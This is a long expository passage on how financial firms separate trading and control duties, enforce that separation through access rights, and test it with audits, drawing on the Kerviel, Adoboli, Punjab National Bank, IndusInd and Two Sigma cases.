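The three men may have been able to hide their losses because they knew how the back office worked. Ni Mathghamhna, in *Rogue Trading Scandals Call Risk Controls into Question*, called Adoboli's intimate knowledge of UBS's back office an advantage and compared him with Kerviel.

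This explanation is mostly irrelevant to Leeson, because he was still in charge of the settlement staff and did not have to remember how they worked. His case shows the danger of letting someone move into trading while keeping their old job.

Kerviel is a better example because his method depended on knowing when each check took place, which middle-office employees learn on the job. But traders can also learn this from clerks' queries, along with what sort of answer the clerks accept. Kerviel received dozens of such queries, so it is impossible to say how much he learned from his earlier middle-office work.

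Former colleagues may also have been more inclined to trust him. The inspectors described his network of personal relationships inside the bank as extensive, but found no collusion when they examined it. Even an honest friend in operations can help a dishonest trader if he sees no reason to ask for a document.

The FSA's notice does not mention Adoboli's earlier career. Any knowledge he had of how the Operations Division worked would have been much less useful to him if its staff had asked for outside evidence.

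### What three cases can prove

Most people who move from operations to trading never hide a loss, so they don't appear in official investigations. To know whether people who make this move are more dangerous than other traders, one would need to know how many there are.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 traders, of whom 200 came from operations. Over ten years, three traders hide losses, two of them from operations. The rate is 1% for former operations staff, eight times the 0.125% for everyone else. But if 600 of the traders had come from operations, the same three cases would give rates of 0.33% and 0.25%, a small difference. The three famous cases give the number of frauds but not the number of traders from each background.

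They are also famous because their losses were so large. A dishonest trader who knows little about the back office may get caught in his first week, and nobody outside the firm hears about it. Operations experience may therefore affect how long a fraud lasts more than whether a trader commits one.

Banning these moves would be a mistake even if the higher rate were correct. In the first version of the example, a ban would have excluded 99 honest people for each dishonest one. Someone who has spent two years clearing breaks also knows why late or careless bookings cause trouble, and will probably make fewer of them. The chance of a trading job attracts able people to operations, where posts might otherwise be even harder to fill. A ban would remove one reason for clerks to please traders, but the firm can get most of that benefit by stopping desks from recruiting the people who check them.

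### Moves in the other direction

Firms have good reasons to move traders into the control functions. A former bond trader who joins product control can recognise an unrealistic price and knows which dealers to call. A few such people would make it easier to address the lack of seniority that PwC criticised.

Traders who move into a control function may check their own trades, or those of friends whose bonuses they used to share. A table of conflicting duties can miss this if it records only what each person does now. Suppose a trader enters an invented forward that starts in 90 days, and moves to operations 30 days later. On day 85 the trade comes up for confirmation, and he confirms it himself. The table shows no conflict because he never held the two duties at the same time, even though he performed both on the same trade.

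A move from operations to trading can create the same problem. For example, a clerk could set up a fictitious counterparty in March, join the trading desk in April and book a trade with that counterparty in June. Removing his old access in April wouldn't prevent this, because the counterparty would already be in the system.

When an employee changes roles, the firm should therefore review his past work as well as what the new role allows him to do. Before someone leaves operations, a colleague should review any counterparties, bank details and exceptions the person recently created or approved. When a trader joins a control function, someone else should handle all the trades he made until they have settled. That could take five years for a trade with that long left to run, so a fixed waiting period of six months is not enough.

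Temporary moves need the same treatment. A short-staffed back office is likely to borrow someone who already knows the systems, and the best-qualified person may be a trader who used to work there. Even a two-week posting would give that trader enough time to confirm a false trade or clear an old break.

### Making moves safer

The simplest safeguard, and a necessary one, is to remove an employee's old system access on the day of the move. It would not have been enough at Société Générale, where the inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had used a colleague's ID without the colleague's knowledge.

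The firm should also send the employee to a different product or desk from the one he used to check. He will then know less about how that desk's trades are confirmed and valued, and have fewer friends among the people who do it. The firm loses the benefit of some of his product knowledge, although his general understanding of settlement will still be useful.

A waiting period of several months between a control job and a trading job, perhaps spent in another department, gives old trades time to settle and lets someone else take over unfinished queries. It does less to stop the employee from using what they know about the controls. Adoboli had left operations long before his first known concealment, so a one-year wait would have expired by then. A trader will also remember that the bank checks provisions at the end of the month, and that knowledge remains useful while the bank keeps the same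 schedule.

Changing the timetable of checks deals with this more directly. Suppose a trader keeps a false entry in the system for 25 days of each 30-day month and removes it before the month-end check, so that the check never finds it. If the firm instead checks on one random day each month, it has an 83% chance of finding the entry in the first month and a 97% chance by the end of the second. Random checks also work against traders who have never worked in operations, which makes them more useful than a rule that applies only to people who have.

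Finally, the firm can review a new trader's bookings more closely for the first year. Someone outside the desk would verify every cancelled, amended or deferred trade with an external source. If the trader makes 40 such entries a month and each takes ten minutes to check, the review takes about one working day a month. Kerviel was taking intraday positions by November 2004 and entered his first known false trades in July 2005, so a year of close review could well have caught them. It would not have caught Adoboli, whose first known concealment came after his first year as a trader.

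In its draft guidelines, CEBS called for "close monitoring" of staff who moved between the front, middle and back offices. One respondent accepted that such moves could be risky, especially within the same product category, but said that labour law made close monitoring problematic. It wanted CEBS to delete "close" and give examples of how a bank should organise the monitoring. CEBS replied that it had clarified the wording and that the guideline applied to the change of position.

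The objection is partly reasonable if monitoring means reading a person's emails because of a job he used to have. An employee who has done nothing wrong could fairly resent that, and it might be illegal in some countries. Reviewing his trades is different, because the bank owns the trading records and already has to check them. If the bank announces the same review for everyone who starts on a trading desk, it also avoids treating former operations staff as suspects.

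The request for examples was also reasonable, because "monitoring" could mean anything from a note in a personnel file to a daily review of someone's work, and a bank will tend to choose the less demanding interpretation. A useful rule would specify who must approve the move, which old duties must end, which trades someone else must take over, and when the extra review stops.

A firm needs similar rules when it moves an entire desk. UBS transferred Adoboli's desk to a new division in April 2011 but moved the supporting staff and systems in stages. It had planned to finish before September but had not done so when it discovered the losses. The desk also went from a supervisor who sat close to the traders in London to one based in the United States. UBS gave the desk higher limits in the meantime, though it could have waited until the people who checked the desk were in place.

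## Enforcing the division through system access and credentials

A rule that divides duties is weak if the firm's systems don't enforce it. At Société Générale, for example, only trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions like those that hid Kerviel's profits, but a trader could also enter them from his own account.

Closing this gap would probably not have stopped the fraud, because most of the large provisions carried the assistant's ID. But it would have left Kerviel without an alternative if the assistant had refused. To check whether duties are separate in practice, a firm therefore has to look at access rights, which are permissions for an account to perform a given action in a system, because job descriptions contain very little information about them.

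### Adding up each person's rights

The check has four steps:

1. List each person's rights across all their accounts, including old accounts and those on outside systems, such as a bank's payment website.
2. Add the rights of every shared account to each person who can use it.
3. Compare each person's total with the forbidden pairs of duties.
4. Remove each conflict, or justify it in writing.

The list in the first step should come from the systems, because a manager tends to describe what an employee does and forget what else the employee's account allows. The second step should include everyone who knows a password, even those who aren't supposed to.

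Suppose a small firm has four employees. Priya is a trader who used to work in operations, and nobody closed her operations account. Tom maintains counterparties' bank details and Elena reconciles the records. Tom and Elena share a login for releasing payments, which a former manager set up so they could cover for each other. Sam confirms trades and values positions. An outside company administers access to the systems.

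| Employee | Rights on own accounts | Rights through the shared login | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Execute and book (trading account); confirm (old operations account) | None | Executing and booking; executing and confirming; booking and confirming |
| Tom | Maintain data | Release payments | Releasing payments and maintaining data |
| Elena | Reconcile | Release payments | Releasing payments and reconciling |
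| Sam | Confirm and value | None | None |

If the firm had checked its six accounts one at a time, it would have found only one of the five conflicts, Priya's ability to execute and book trades, because no other account holds a forbidden pair of permissions. The other four appear only when someone combines the permissions from all the accounts each person can use.

Closing Priya's old account removes two conflicts. The firm can remove two more by closing the shared login and letting Sam release payments under his own name, since releasing payments doesn't conflict with confirming or valuing. It should then repeat the check, because moving a right can create a new conflict. If the firm had given Priya the right to release payments, for example, she could have paid the margin on a position she was hiding.

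Priya can still execute and book trades, and the firm may decide to accept this because it wants traders to enter their own deals. The written justification should name who accepted the risk and the check that makes up for it, such as Sam confirming each of Priya's trades on the day she enters it. The exception should also have an expiry date, because otherwise the firm may keep it long after Sam has become too busy to confirm the trades.

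A larger firm can automate most of this. The table of conflicting duties contains 21 pairs if it pairs administering access with each of the other seven duties, so a firm with 400 employees has 8,400 combinations to test. A computer can test them in seconds, but finding out who knows which passwords takes much longer, and the accuracy of the result depends on that information.

The firm also has to describe each right precisely. If it records only that traders can "adjust positions", the comparison won't show that the same permission lets them enter provisions. Limits on amounts matter too, since a right to approve payments up to €10,000 is very different from a right to approve any payment.

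### What a shared login destroys

Many firms use two-party control for payments, a rule that a sensitive action needs the approval of a second authorised person. Suppose the system requires one account to prepare each payment and a different account to release it. If Tom can prepare payments on his own account and has the login for a shared account that can release them, he can do both steps himself. The system will treat the rule as satisfied because two accounts were used.

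A shared login also leaves the firm without evidence of who acted. If €500,000 goes to the wrong bank account, the log will show only the name of the shared login. Tom and Elena can both deny having used it, and the log gives an honest employee no way to prove that someone else did. The firm may be able to work out which computer sent the payment, but this won't help much if Tom and Elena sit at the same desk.

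Borrowing a colleague's personal password can be even worse than using a shared account, because the log then shows the name of someone who may have been away from their desk. Investigators who know that an account is shared will treat its log with caution, but they have less reason to doubt a record that appears to identify someone.

Access through a shared password is hard to revoke. When an employee leaves the firm, closing their personal account doesn't stop them from using the shared one. Somebody has to change the password and tell everyone else who uses it, which is easy to put off in a busy office.

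### Whether Kerviel used colleagues' codes

Early reports of the loss at Société Générale said that Kerviel had used colleagues' access codes, and the claim was widely repeated. The bank's first task force thought it had found seven cases of improper access. But Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (20 February 2008) includes the inspectors' interim finding that none of the seven had been proven and that the task force had misinterpreted its information.

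The inspectors were still looking into the matter at that point. In their final report, in May, they said they had not detected the use of anyone else's ID without that person's knowledge. This leaves open the possibility that a colleague let Kerviel use theirs. The inspectors could also have missed something, since a log can't always show who was at the keyboard. Still, after four months of investigation, nothing in the bank's own findings supports the claim that he stole his colleagues' codes.

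The distinction affects which remedy a bank should choose. Société Générale's first corrective measures, announced in February, included plans to introduce biometric identification, such as fingerprint checks, and to speed up its existing work on managing access. Biometrics make it harder to use another person's account, but they would not have stopped a trader from logging in as himself and entering a provision that the system should have rejected. The work on access management was more relevant to that problem.

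### Payment-message passwords at Punjab National Bank

The evidence that employees shared passwords is much stronger at Punjab National Bank, a large state-controlled Indian bank that reported a fraud in January 2018. The fraud involved guarantees for import finance rather than trading, but the bank relied on a similar division between the person who makes a commitment and the person who checks it.

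The guarantees, called letters of undertaking, let Indian importers borrow from foreign banks on Punjab National Bank's promise to repay the loan if the importer didn't. Staff sent each guarantee through SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages, and were supposed to record it separately in the bank's own system. The two systems were not connected, so a guarantee could bind the bank without appearing in its records.

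According to Indian police documents filed in court, Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch, issued fraudulent guarantees for companies owned by jewellers. Astro Awani and Firstpost reported from these documents that his SWIFT passwords let him both send a message and check it, and that in some cases a more junior official could do the same.

The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a high-level SWIFT password and shared it with employees and directors of a company belonging to Nirav Modi, one of the jewellers. If so, customers could have approved guarantees for their own borrowing.

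This last claim needs some caution because it comes from a newspaper's account of a police interview. According to Hindustan Times' *UK court rejects Nirav Modi's plea to reopen extradition case*, London's High Court acknowledged in March 2026 that the use of banned treatment to obtain confessions in India was "commonplace and endemic". That is a reason not to rely on a reported confession alone, though it is not evidence of how police treated Shetty. His lawyer has said he is not guilty. The International Chamber of Commerce reported that he admitted issuing the guarantees but denied profiting from them.

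The missing records are better documented. In *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), an extradition case at Westminster Magistrates' Court, the judge summarised evidence that staff had left 1,208 guarantees for Modi's group out of the bank's system between 2011 and 2017. The 150 still outstanding were worth 64.98 billion rupees, or about $1 billion. Modi's lawyers argued that the borrowing was an ordinary commercial arrangement and that the bank's senior managers knew about it. The judge thought the only reasonable explanation for the missing entries was that someone wanted to mislead the bank and avoid detection. He had to decide only whether there was enough evidence for a trial, so his findings are not a verdict. In September 2026, The Tribune's *CBI arrests Nirav Modi's aide Sandeep Mistry after extradition from UAE* still described the accusations as allegations.

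The bank's own investigators also found that Shetty's access rights were far too broad. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) reports that an employee at his level should have needed a more senior signature for transactions above 2.5 million rupees. Shetty had unlimited approval powers, and the investigators did not explain how he got them. The 150 outstanding guarantees averaged 433 million rupees each, about 173 times the proper limit. The bank would have needed that limit even if employees had never shared passwords, since a second approver at the same branch might have agreed to the transactions.

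A record of every change to access rights could have shown who removed the limit and when. It would also have helped to test Modi's claim that the bank knew about the arrangement. That claim would be stronger if a senior manager had approved the change to allow the arrangement than if Shetty or a friend in the IT department had made the change without approval.

Shetty also kept his access unusually long. Bank policy was to move officers after three years in the same office, but he stayed at the branch for seven. The bank ordered his transfer three times but never carried it out. He retired in May 2017. The fraud came to light the following January, when Modi's companies asked for new guarantees and another official told a colleague to demand full cash cover.

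Even with the shared passwords, the branch could have found the guarantees quickly by comparing each day's SWIFT messages with its own records. The bank's rules required this comparison, and the investigators believed it would have exposed the fraud at the start. Another sign of the fraud was that the bank collected only 78 million rupees in commission on the 150 guarantees, about 3% of the 2.37 billion it should have charged. *RBI’s statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018), issued by the Reserve Bank of India, blamed both dishonest employees and a failure of internal controls, which fits this evidence better than blaming the passwords alone.

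### Changing live models at Two Sigma

An employee with no right to trade may also be able to commit a firm's money. Two Sigma, a large New York hedge fund firm, uses computer models to decide which securities to buy and sell for its clients. Anyone who can change a model's parameters, the settings that affect its decisions, can change the trades.

In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against two companies in the Two Sigma group over this kind of access. The SEC found that by March 2019 employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's models, including that staff could alter live parameters without approval. The firm did not deal with these weaknesses until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

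The two companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Two Sigma also repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had been harmed. The SEC's case was partly about the firm's delay in dealing with unrestricted access to a set of parameters, a weakness its own staff had recognised. The firm had neither written adequate rules to address the weakness nor properly supervised the employee who used it.

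In September 2025 the authorities charged Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he manipulated the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. He also faces criminal charges of fraud and money laundering. *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud* (Stempel, 2025) reports that, according to the authorities, Wu made $23.5 million from the scheme and caused $165 million of harm to clients. Two Sigma has agreed to make payments, but the claims against Wu are allegations.

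The usual checks on a trade would not have helped much. Suppose a model buys 1,000 index futures whenever it forecasts a rise of more than 1%. Someone lowers the threshold to 0.2%, and the model starts buying on days when it should have done nothing. The exchange confirms each trade, the positions match the clearing house's statement, and the margin payments are correct. Product control can value the positions accurately because the trades are real. The firm is wrong only in assuming that the model still works as approved.

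A firm can prevent this by letting researchers read the live parameters but not change them. A researcher would propose a new value, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on that model's results would test and release it. The firm should also keep a copy of the approved parameters that researchers can't edit and compare it with the live ones every day, so that an unapproved change would show up by the next morning.

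The charges against Wu also suggest that a firm should remove a suspect's access and preserve the logs before asking for an explanation. According to Foley & Lardner, a law firm, Wu allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones after Two Sigma had uncovered the scheme. An innocent employee would lose a few days of access, but the firm would still have the evidence if the explanation turned out not to be innocent.

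### Administrators and automated accounts

Whoever administers access can usually bypass the separation of duties entirely. At 14:00, an administrator could give himself the right to release payments, then send one and remove the right at 14:20. He could also reset a colleague's password and log in as that person. At Barings, Nick Leeson had installed the back-office system himself, which gave him a similar advantage over anyone trying to check it.

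A monthly list of access rights won't show a right that was granted for only 20 minutes. The firm needs a log of every access change, including password resets, that the administrators can't edit. Someone outside their team should match each change to an approved request. The administrators shouldn't approve requests themselves or have any duties in the trading process. In a small firm, an outside company can administer access while the owner receives the log, as long as the company can't alter it.

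Service accounts, which programs use to log in to systems, are easy to overlook because they don't belong to a person. A program that copies trades from the booking system to the settlement system every night may need an account that can read the first and write to the second. If a developer has typed the account's password into the code, everyone who can read the code can use the account. Someone who can edit the code may not need the password, because they can add an instruction and wait for the program to run it.

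The access check should therefore treat a service account as a shared login and count its rights as belonging to everyone who can read its password or change its program without another person's approval. In the example of the four employees, suppose Priya maintains a small program that updates the prices used for valuation. She then has a second way to change the value of her positions, even though her own accounts give her no access to the price data. AI agents that work with an employee's credentials create a similar problem.

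The firm can give each program its own account with only the rights it needs, and name an employee responsible for it. It should keep the account's password in a secure store that releases it to the program without showing it to staff. A second person should approve changes to the code. Priya's program could still fetch prices, but someone else would have to maintain it.

### Emergencies and slow approvals

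Some emergencies justify giving someone extra access. Suppose a margin payment is due at 10:00 and Sam, the only employee who can release it, is in hospital. If the firm misses the deadline, the clearing house may close the firm's positions at a bad price. Tom and Elena know how to make the payment, but giving either of them Sam's access would create a conflict of duties.

The best solution is to appoint a deputy from outside the team in advance, perhaps the finance director, with a personal account that is ready to use. For rarer problems, a firm can keep an emergency account whose password is locked away. Two people should have to open it, and the system should immediately alert someone who isn't involved. The access should end after a few hours, and the firm should change the password and review every action the next day. It should also count how often it uses the account, because regular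 use is a sign of a staffing problem.

Ordinary delays put more pressure on staff than emergencies do, because they happen all the time. If a firm handles 60 access requests a year and takes five working days to complete each one, its employees spend a total of 300 working days without access they need. A new clerk can wait for access while payments pile up or use a colleague's password right away, and her manager may well suggest using the password.

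Banning shared passwords without speeding up approvals will mostly lead people to hide them. That makes the access check less accurate, because the firm can't count a shared login's rights toward each person who uses it if it doesn't know the login is shared. A better start is to ask everyone which accounts they share, promise not to punish honest answers, and replace those accounts within a week or two. After that, the firm can reasonably discipline people for sharing.

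Most delays are also avoidable. The firm knows when a new clerk will start, so it can approve her access beforehand. It can define a standard set of rights for each job and check each set once against the forbidden pairs, leaving only unusual requests for individual review. For holiday cover, it can grant rights that expire automatically after a fixed period. It still has to check the replacement's combined rights, because a right that was harmless for the absent colleague may form a forbidden pair with one the replacement already holds.

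## Testing whether the division works

A review of access rights shows what each account can do, but not whether the clerk who receives the clearing house's statement reads it or would recognise an invented trade. Anyone who has to judge a firm's arrangements, such as an internal auditor or a director, also needs to test whether these checks work in practice.

A written procedure shows only that the firm has designed a check. Signed daily records suggest that people perform it. To find out whether the check would catch a false trade, the tester has to run a false trade through it.

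It is easy to confuse whether a control exists, whether it is carried out and whether it can expose fraud. UBS's report on cancelled and late futures trades existed on paper before it worked. At Société Générale, Kerviel's manager had to check that the desk's net position stayed within a limit of €125 million, and the bank's inspectors found that he did this satisfactorily. The check could not expose the fraud, because the false trades had already cancelled out the real ones in the net position. An auditor who asked for proof of the limit check would have found nothing wrong.

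### How UBS passed its own reviews

UBS had plenty of warning. In the July 2008 review prompted by Kerviel's fraud, its operational risk staff found no evidence of weaknesses that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period, but they did list some problems, and they followed these up in December 2010. The FSA's account allows a comparison with what happened next:

| Finding in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | Adoboli's desk in summer 2011 |
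|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | A new supervisory system had made such patterns easier to see | The fund reports went to a former supervisor, and the futures reports went to nobody and then to the traders |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | Reporting to supervisors had improved | The new supervisor did not receive the reports on cancelled, amended and late trades |
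| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had solved this | Junior staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
| Exchange-traded funds might need their own review because they were more complex | No review was needed, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk | The desk lost $2.3 billion |

The conclusions in the middle column mostly describe work that UBS had done, such as installing a system and training people. The training was meant to get clerks to reject bad explanations, but the FSA mentions no test of whether they had started to do so.

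The 2008 review may have been right about the bank at the time, since Adoboli's first known concealment came five months later. The FSA was also satisfied with UBS's plans to fix the problems. The follow-up is harder to defend, because by December 2010 Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years, although on a much smaller scale than in 2011, and his desk was the one the bank decided not to review.

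An audit can cover a desk without testing the controls that matter most there. In June 2010, UBS's internal auditors reported that the bank did not always ensure that desk supervisors received the reports they needed. They rated this a medium risk, so it did not go to the board's risk and audit committees. They could also close issues of this grade without testing whether the fix had worked. For example, an auditor might accept an updated distribution list as proof instead of checking who had received a sample of recent alerts. The FSA says the auditors were satisfied, but not which method they used. A year later, the reports for Adoboli's desk were going to the wrong person.

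In July 2011, the auditors raised a more serious issue about who was responsible for checking that the same system received complete data, and about how it filtered late, cancelled and amended trades before producing alerts. Managers had until 31 December to deal with it, but UBS discovered the loss in September. A firm that doesn't know whether its alerts are complete should have someone read the unfiltered list of those trades until it knows.

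The FSA also counted an earlier case against UBS. In 2009 it had fined the bank £8 million over its London wealth management business, partly because managers had not properly challenged employees or acted on warning signs. UBS did not properly consider whether other parts of the branch had the same weaknesses. When a test fails in one department, a firm has good reason to repeat it in the others.

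Regulators also rely on written evidence. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade by computer with their own money. The FCA began with each firm's self-assessment and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings. It found that some firms had outdated policies and that ownership of some controls was poorly defined, but judged that all ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. This method is good at finding missing documents and unclear responsibilities, but it provides weaker evidence that a check would stop a bad order.

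The FCA then used attestations to make sure two of the firms improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. In an attestation, a senior person confirms in writing that the firm has done something, which makes someone accountable but still relies on the firm's own account.

### Tracing trades from execution to cash

The first test is to follow a few dozen real trades through the firm, chosen from an outside record such as the clearing house's statement. For the purchase of 1,000 index futures in the earlier examples, the tester would look for the entry in each of the firm's systems, the comparison with the clearing statement, the €500,000 margin payment and the loss in the ledger. At each stage she should write down who acted and where that person got the information. If a clerk's only evidence came from the trader,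 the division failed for that trade, even if every figure is correct.

A tester who starts from outside records can find real trades that are missing from the firm's books. This test can't find invented trades, such as Kerviel's false futures, because they have no outside record. The tester therefore also needs to pick entries in the books and check that each has a matching outside record.

Both samples should include internal trades, trades with deferred dates and manual entries, because firms often exempt whole categories from a check. Société Générale did not confirm internal trades, and Macquarie's daily comparison left out trades with a future clearing date, so a sample of ordinary trades would have missed both gaps.

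### Back-office entries at IndusInd

IndusInd Bank, a private-sector Indian lender, shows why working backwards matters. In March 2025 it disclosed errors in its derivatives accounting, which it expected to cost about 2.35% of its net worth. Reuters' *How Indian bank IndusInd's push for profits and lax controls drove it to a crisis* (2025) describes the arrangement, citing unnamed sources. One desk managed the bank's foreign-currency deposits and passed their risks to the treasury desk through internal trades. The treasury desk then hedged with outside parties. The bank valued the outside trades at market prices but not the internal ones, so losses on the internal trades stayed hidden.

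IndusInd Bank's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2025) gives the main cause as incorrect accounting for the internal trades, especially those that ended early. This accounting produced profits that existed only on paper. The bank wrote off 19.6 billion rupees of these profits, which had built up since the financial year 2015–16.

The treasury back office apparently posted manual entries to offset the trading desk's losses. This finding comes from a confidential PwC review, which Outlook Business described in June 2026, citing the Economic Times. By March 2024 the entries had created a claim of 22.0 billion rupees on the desk that managed the deposits. After subtracting 3.8 billion of costs that desk had recorded, PwC calculated that the bank's profit and assets were 18.2 billion rupees too high. It also found weaknesses in how employees checked colleagues' entries.

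If this account is accurate, the bank had separated trading from record-keeping, but the record-keepers themselves removed the traders' losses. A tester who started from the outside hedges might have found nothing wrong, because those trades were real. She could instead have started from the claim of 22.0 billion rupees and asked who outside the bank owed the money. No outsider owed it, because the debt was between two of the bank's own desks.

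Reading IndusInd's policies would not have been enough. Outlook Business' *KPMG, EY Flagged 'No Issues' at IndusInd*, which also relies on the Economic Times, reports that by July 2024 the internal audit team, helped by the accounting firm EY, had shared some concerns about deal authorisation and valuation but flagged "no issues" with the official derivatives policies.

Some employees already knew about the problem by then. India's securities regulator issued an interim order on suspected insider trading, which IndusInd Bank (2025) attached to a stock exchange filing. The regulator preliminarily found that an internal team had noticed the incorrect accounting in September 2023, almost a year and a half before the bank told the public. In December 2023 the chief financial officer circulated an estimate of 15.7 billion rupees, which he said the treasury back office had confirmed. According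 to PwC, that office had also posted the entries. The regulator issued the order without first hearing the people it named, so its findings are provisional.

### Attempting forbidden actions

The second test is to try things that the system should refuse. Firms usually keep a copy of their trading systems for trying out changes, and a tester can log in there with an ordinary trader's rights. The earlier cases suggest a list of things to attempt:

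- enter a provision of €50 million;
- book a trade with "pending" as the counterparty;
- record an internal sale without naming the desk that bought;
- enter a share price 16% away from the market;
- release a payment, or change a counterparty's bank details.

For each attempt, the tester records whether the system blocked it, allowed it with an alert, or allowed it without an alert. Several of these attempts would have gone through without an alert at Société Générale or UBS. The test copy must have the same settings as the live system, so someone should compare the two first. Otherwise the firm may be testing a rule that it never switched on for real trades.

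The FCA found that many of the firms it reviewed apply their order limits on an internal server, so an order that breaches them cannot leave the firm. A tester can check this in an afternoon by sending an oversized order through the copy. The FCA also found that, during testing, some firms concentrated on whether their algorithms worked properly and considered the risk of misconduct more thoroughly only after the trades. Finding out that an algorithm can manipulate a price usually costs less before it trades than afterwards.

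People need a similar test. The tester can plant false breaks among the real ones in a training copy of the daily comparison, and give each a plausible explanation, supposedly from a trader. To pass, a clerk must ask for outside evidence. Some of the explanations should be true, because a clerk who rejects them all isn't using much judgement either.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often staff miss breaks. Even if they catch all 20 planted breaks, their true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). They may also be more careful because they know about the test, so it's better to spread the planted breaks over several months.

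### Following cancelled and late trades to the reviewer

Next, the tester takes a random sample of cancelled, amended and late trades and finds out who reviewed each one. If a share *p* of them lacks a proper review, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of these is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 5% unreviewed and a sample of 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The same sample is much less useful when the problem is rarer:

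| Share without review | Chance that a sample of 60 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 2,995 |

If all 60 sampled cancellations were reviewed, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all cancellations went unreviewed. On a desk with 2,000 cancellations a year, almost 100 could still have gone unreviewed. The test is a good way to check whether a firm generally performs the review, but it can easily miss one dishonest trader.

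To find the trader, the tester should sample more heavily from traders who cancel unusually often. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 cancellations are false and all belong to one trader, who made 200 in total. A random sample of 60 from the whole desk has slightly less than an even chance of including a false one. If the tester notices that this trader cancels far more than his colleagues and takes all 60 from his 200, she is almost certain to include one. She should use both samples, because the random one also covers traders who don't stand out.

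The tester may not recognise a false trade even when it is in her sample. If she recognises only half the false trades she examines, her chance of finding one with the random sample falls to about 26%. She should therefore ask for outside evidence of every cancellation in the sample, not just the reviewer's approval. Checking 60 cancellations at ten minutes each takes ten hours. By comparison, UBS had spent about £16 million on the independent investigation by November 2012.

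The sample must also come from the system's complete log. A sample drawn from UBS's supervisory reports before 26 August 2011 would have contained no futures, which caused most of the loss.

Managers often dismiss a single failure as an isolated mistake. One unreviewed cancellation in a sample of 60 is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.7%, so the tester should take a larger sample before accepting that explanation. Some firms in the FCA's review test their handling of market abuse alerts in the same way, by reviewing random samples of closed alerts again.

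### Finding out who receives the alerts

The fourth test is to trace an alert to the person who receives it. The tester either enters an oversized trade in the test system to trigger an alert or picks a recent real one, then contacts the recipient. She asks whether they still supervise the desk, what they did about the alert, and whether they gain anything from the desk's profits.

A tester can check whether supervisors receive the reports they are meant to review by asking them for the latest copy. In the summer of 2011, Adoboli's supervisor in the United States was not receiving UBS's report on cancelled trades, and a phone call asking him for it could have revealed the problem. A firm should repeat this test whenever a desk changes supervisor, since that is when distribution lists go out of date.

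It should also test what happens when the recipient is away. UBS's auditors found in June 2010 that the bank had no effective procedure for supervisors to delegate their duties during leave, and that the compliance department did not monitor how supervisors dealt with irregular alerts.

A report that stops working is harder to notice than one sent to the wrong person, because its recipients may assume there was nothing to report. The firm can enter a clearly marked dummy trade every day, keep it out of the risk figures and accounts, and then cancel it. If the trade is missing from the next morning's report, the report is not working.

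Even an alert that reaches the right person may get little attention. The FCA found that at some firms a few staff were responsible for a significant volume of market abuse alerts. The tester can divide the working day by the number of alerts each person closes a day to see whether they have enough time to verify an explanation.

### Asking who last refused an explanation

In the last test, the tester interviews each member of the control staff, asking when they last rejected a trader's explanation, which trade it concerned, and what happened afterwards.

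If nobody can remember rejecting a trader's explanation, the staff are probably not checking. Even honest traders make mistakes. If 1% of their explanations were wrong, a team that checked 1,000 properly would expect to reject about ten, and the chance of its finding none would be less than 1 in 20,000. In December 2010, UBS could have asked its staff for an example of a rejected explanation instead of relying on their training.

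The tester should check staff's answers against the records, because they may remember being tougher than they were. She should also ask what happened to the clerk who refused. If the head trader complained and the clerk's manager sided with him, the clerk's colleagues will have learned not to refuse.

Managers' reactions to broken rules are also useful evidence. Adoboli's desk exceeded its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. Once, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit while making clear that it needed permission to exceed the limit. Despite the reminder, staff who saw that message could reasonably have concluded that a profitable breach was forgivable. Another time, Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission. Nobody took any specific action on the other two breaches.

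In July 2005, Kerviel's first manager at Société Générale found that he held an unhedged position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. The manager reprimanded Kerviel but did not formally record it, and he missed the false trades that hid the position. The manager who took over in 2007 told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions from him and from the control staff. A written record of the reprimand might have made the new manager less trusting.

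Some employees accept explanations because they don't understand the business well enough to dispute them. At some firms in the FCA's review, compliance staff had limited technical knowledge of algorithmic trading, which made it harder for them to challenge it. The tester can check for this by asking a compliance officer to explain, without the desk's help, why one of the firm's algorithms made a particular trade. If the officer can't, making compliance more independent won't help much until the firm trains its staff or hires someone who can.

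### Collusion and unfamiliar frauds

A firm could pass all five tests and still have a serious fraud. If two employees collude, their records look the same as those of two people who are checking each other properly. The payment has two approvals and the cancellation has a reviewer. The tester can't rule out collusion, but she can make it harder by insisting on evidence from outside the firm, because the employees then need to forge that evidence or recruit an outsider.

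Even a full investigation may not show whether staff colluded. In almost four months, Société Générale's inspectors reviewed emails and recorded phone calls for the most important people and periods, but could not establish whether Kerviel's assistant had colluded with him. People running a routine test have far less time and access.

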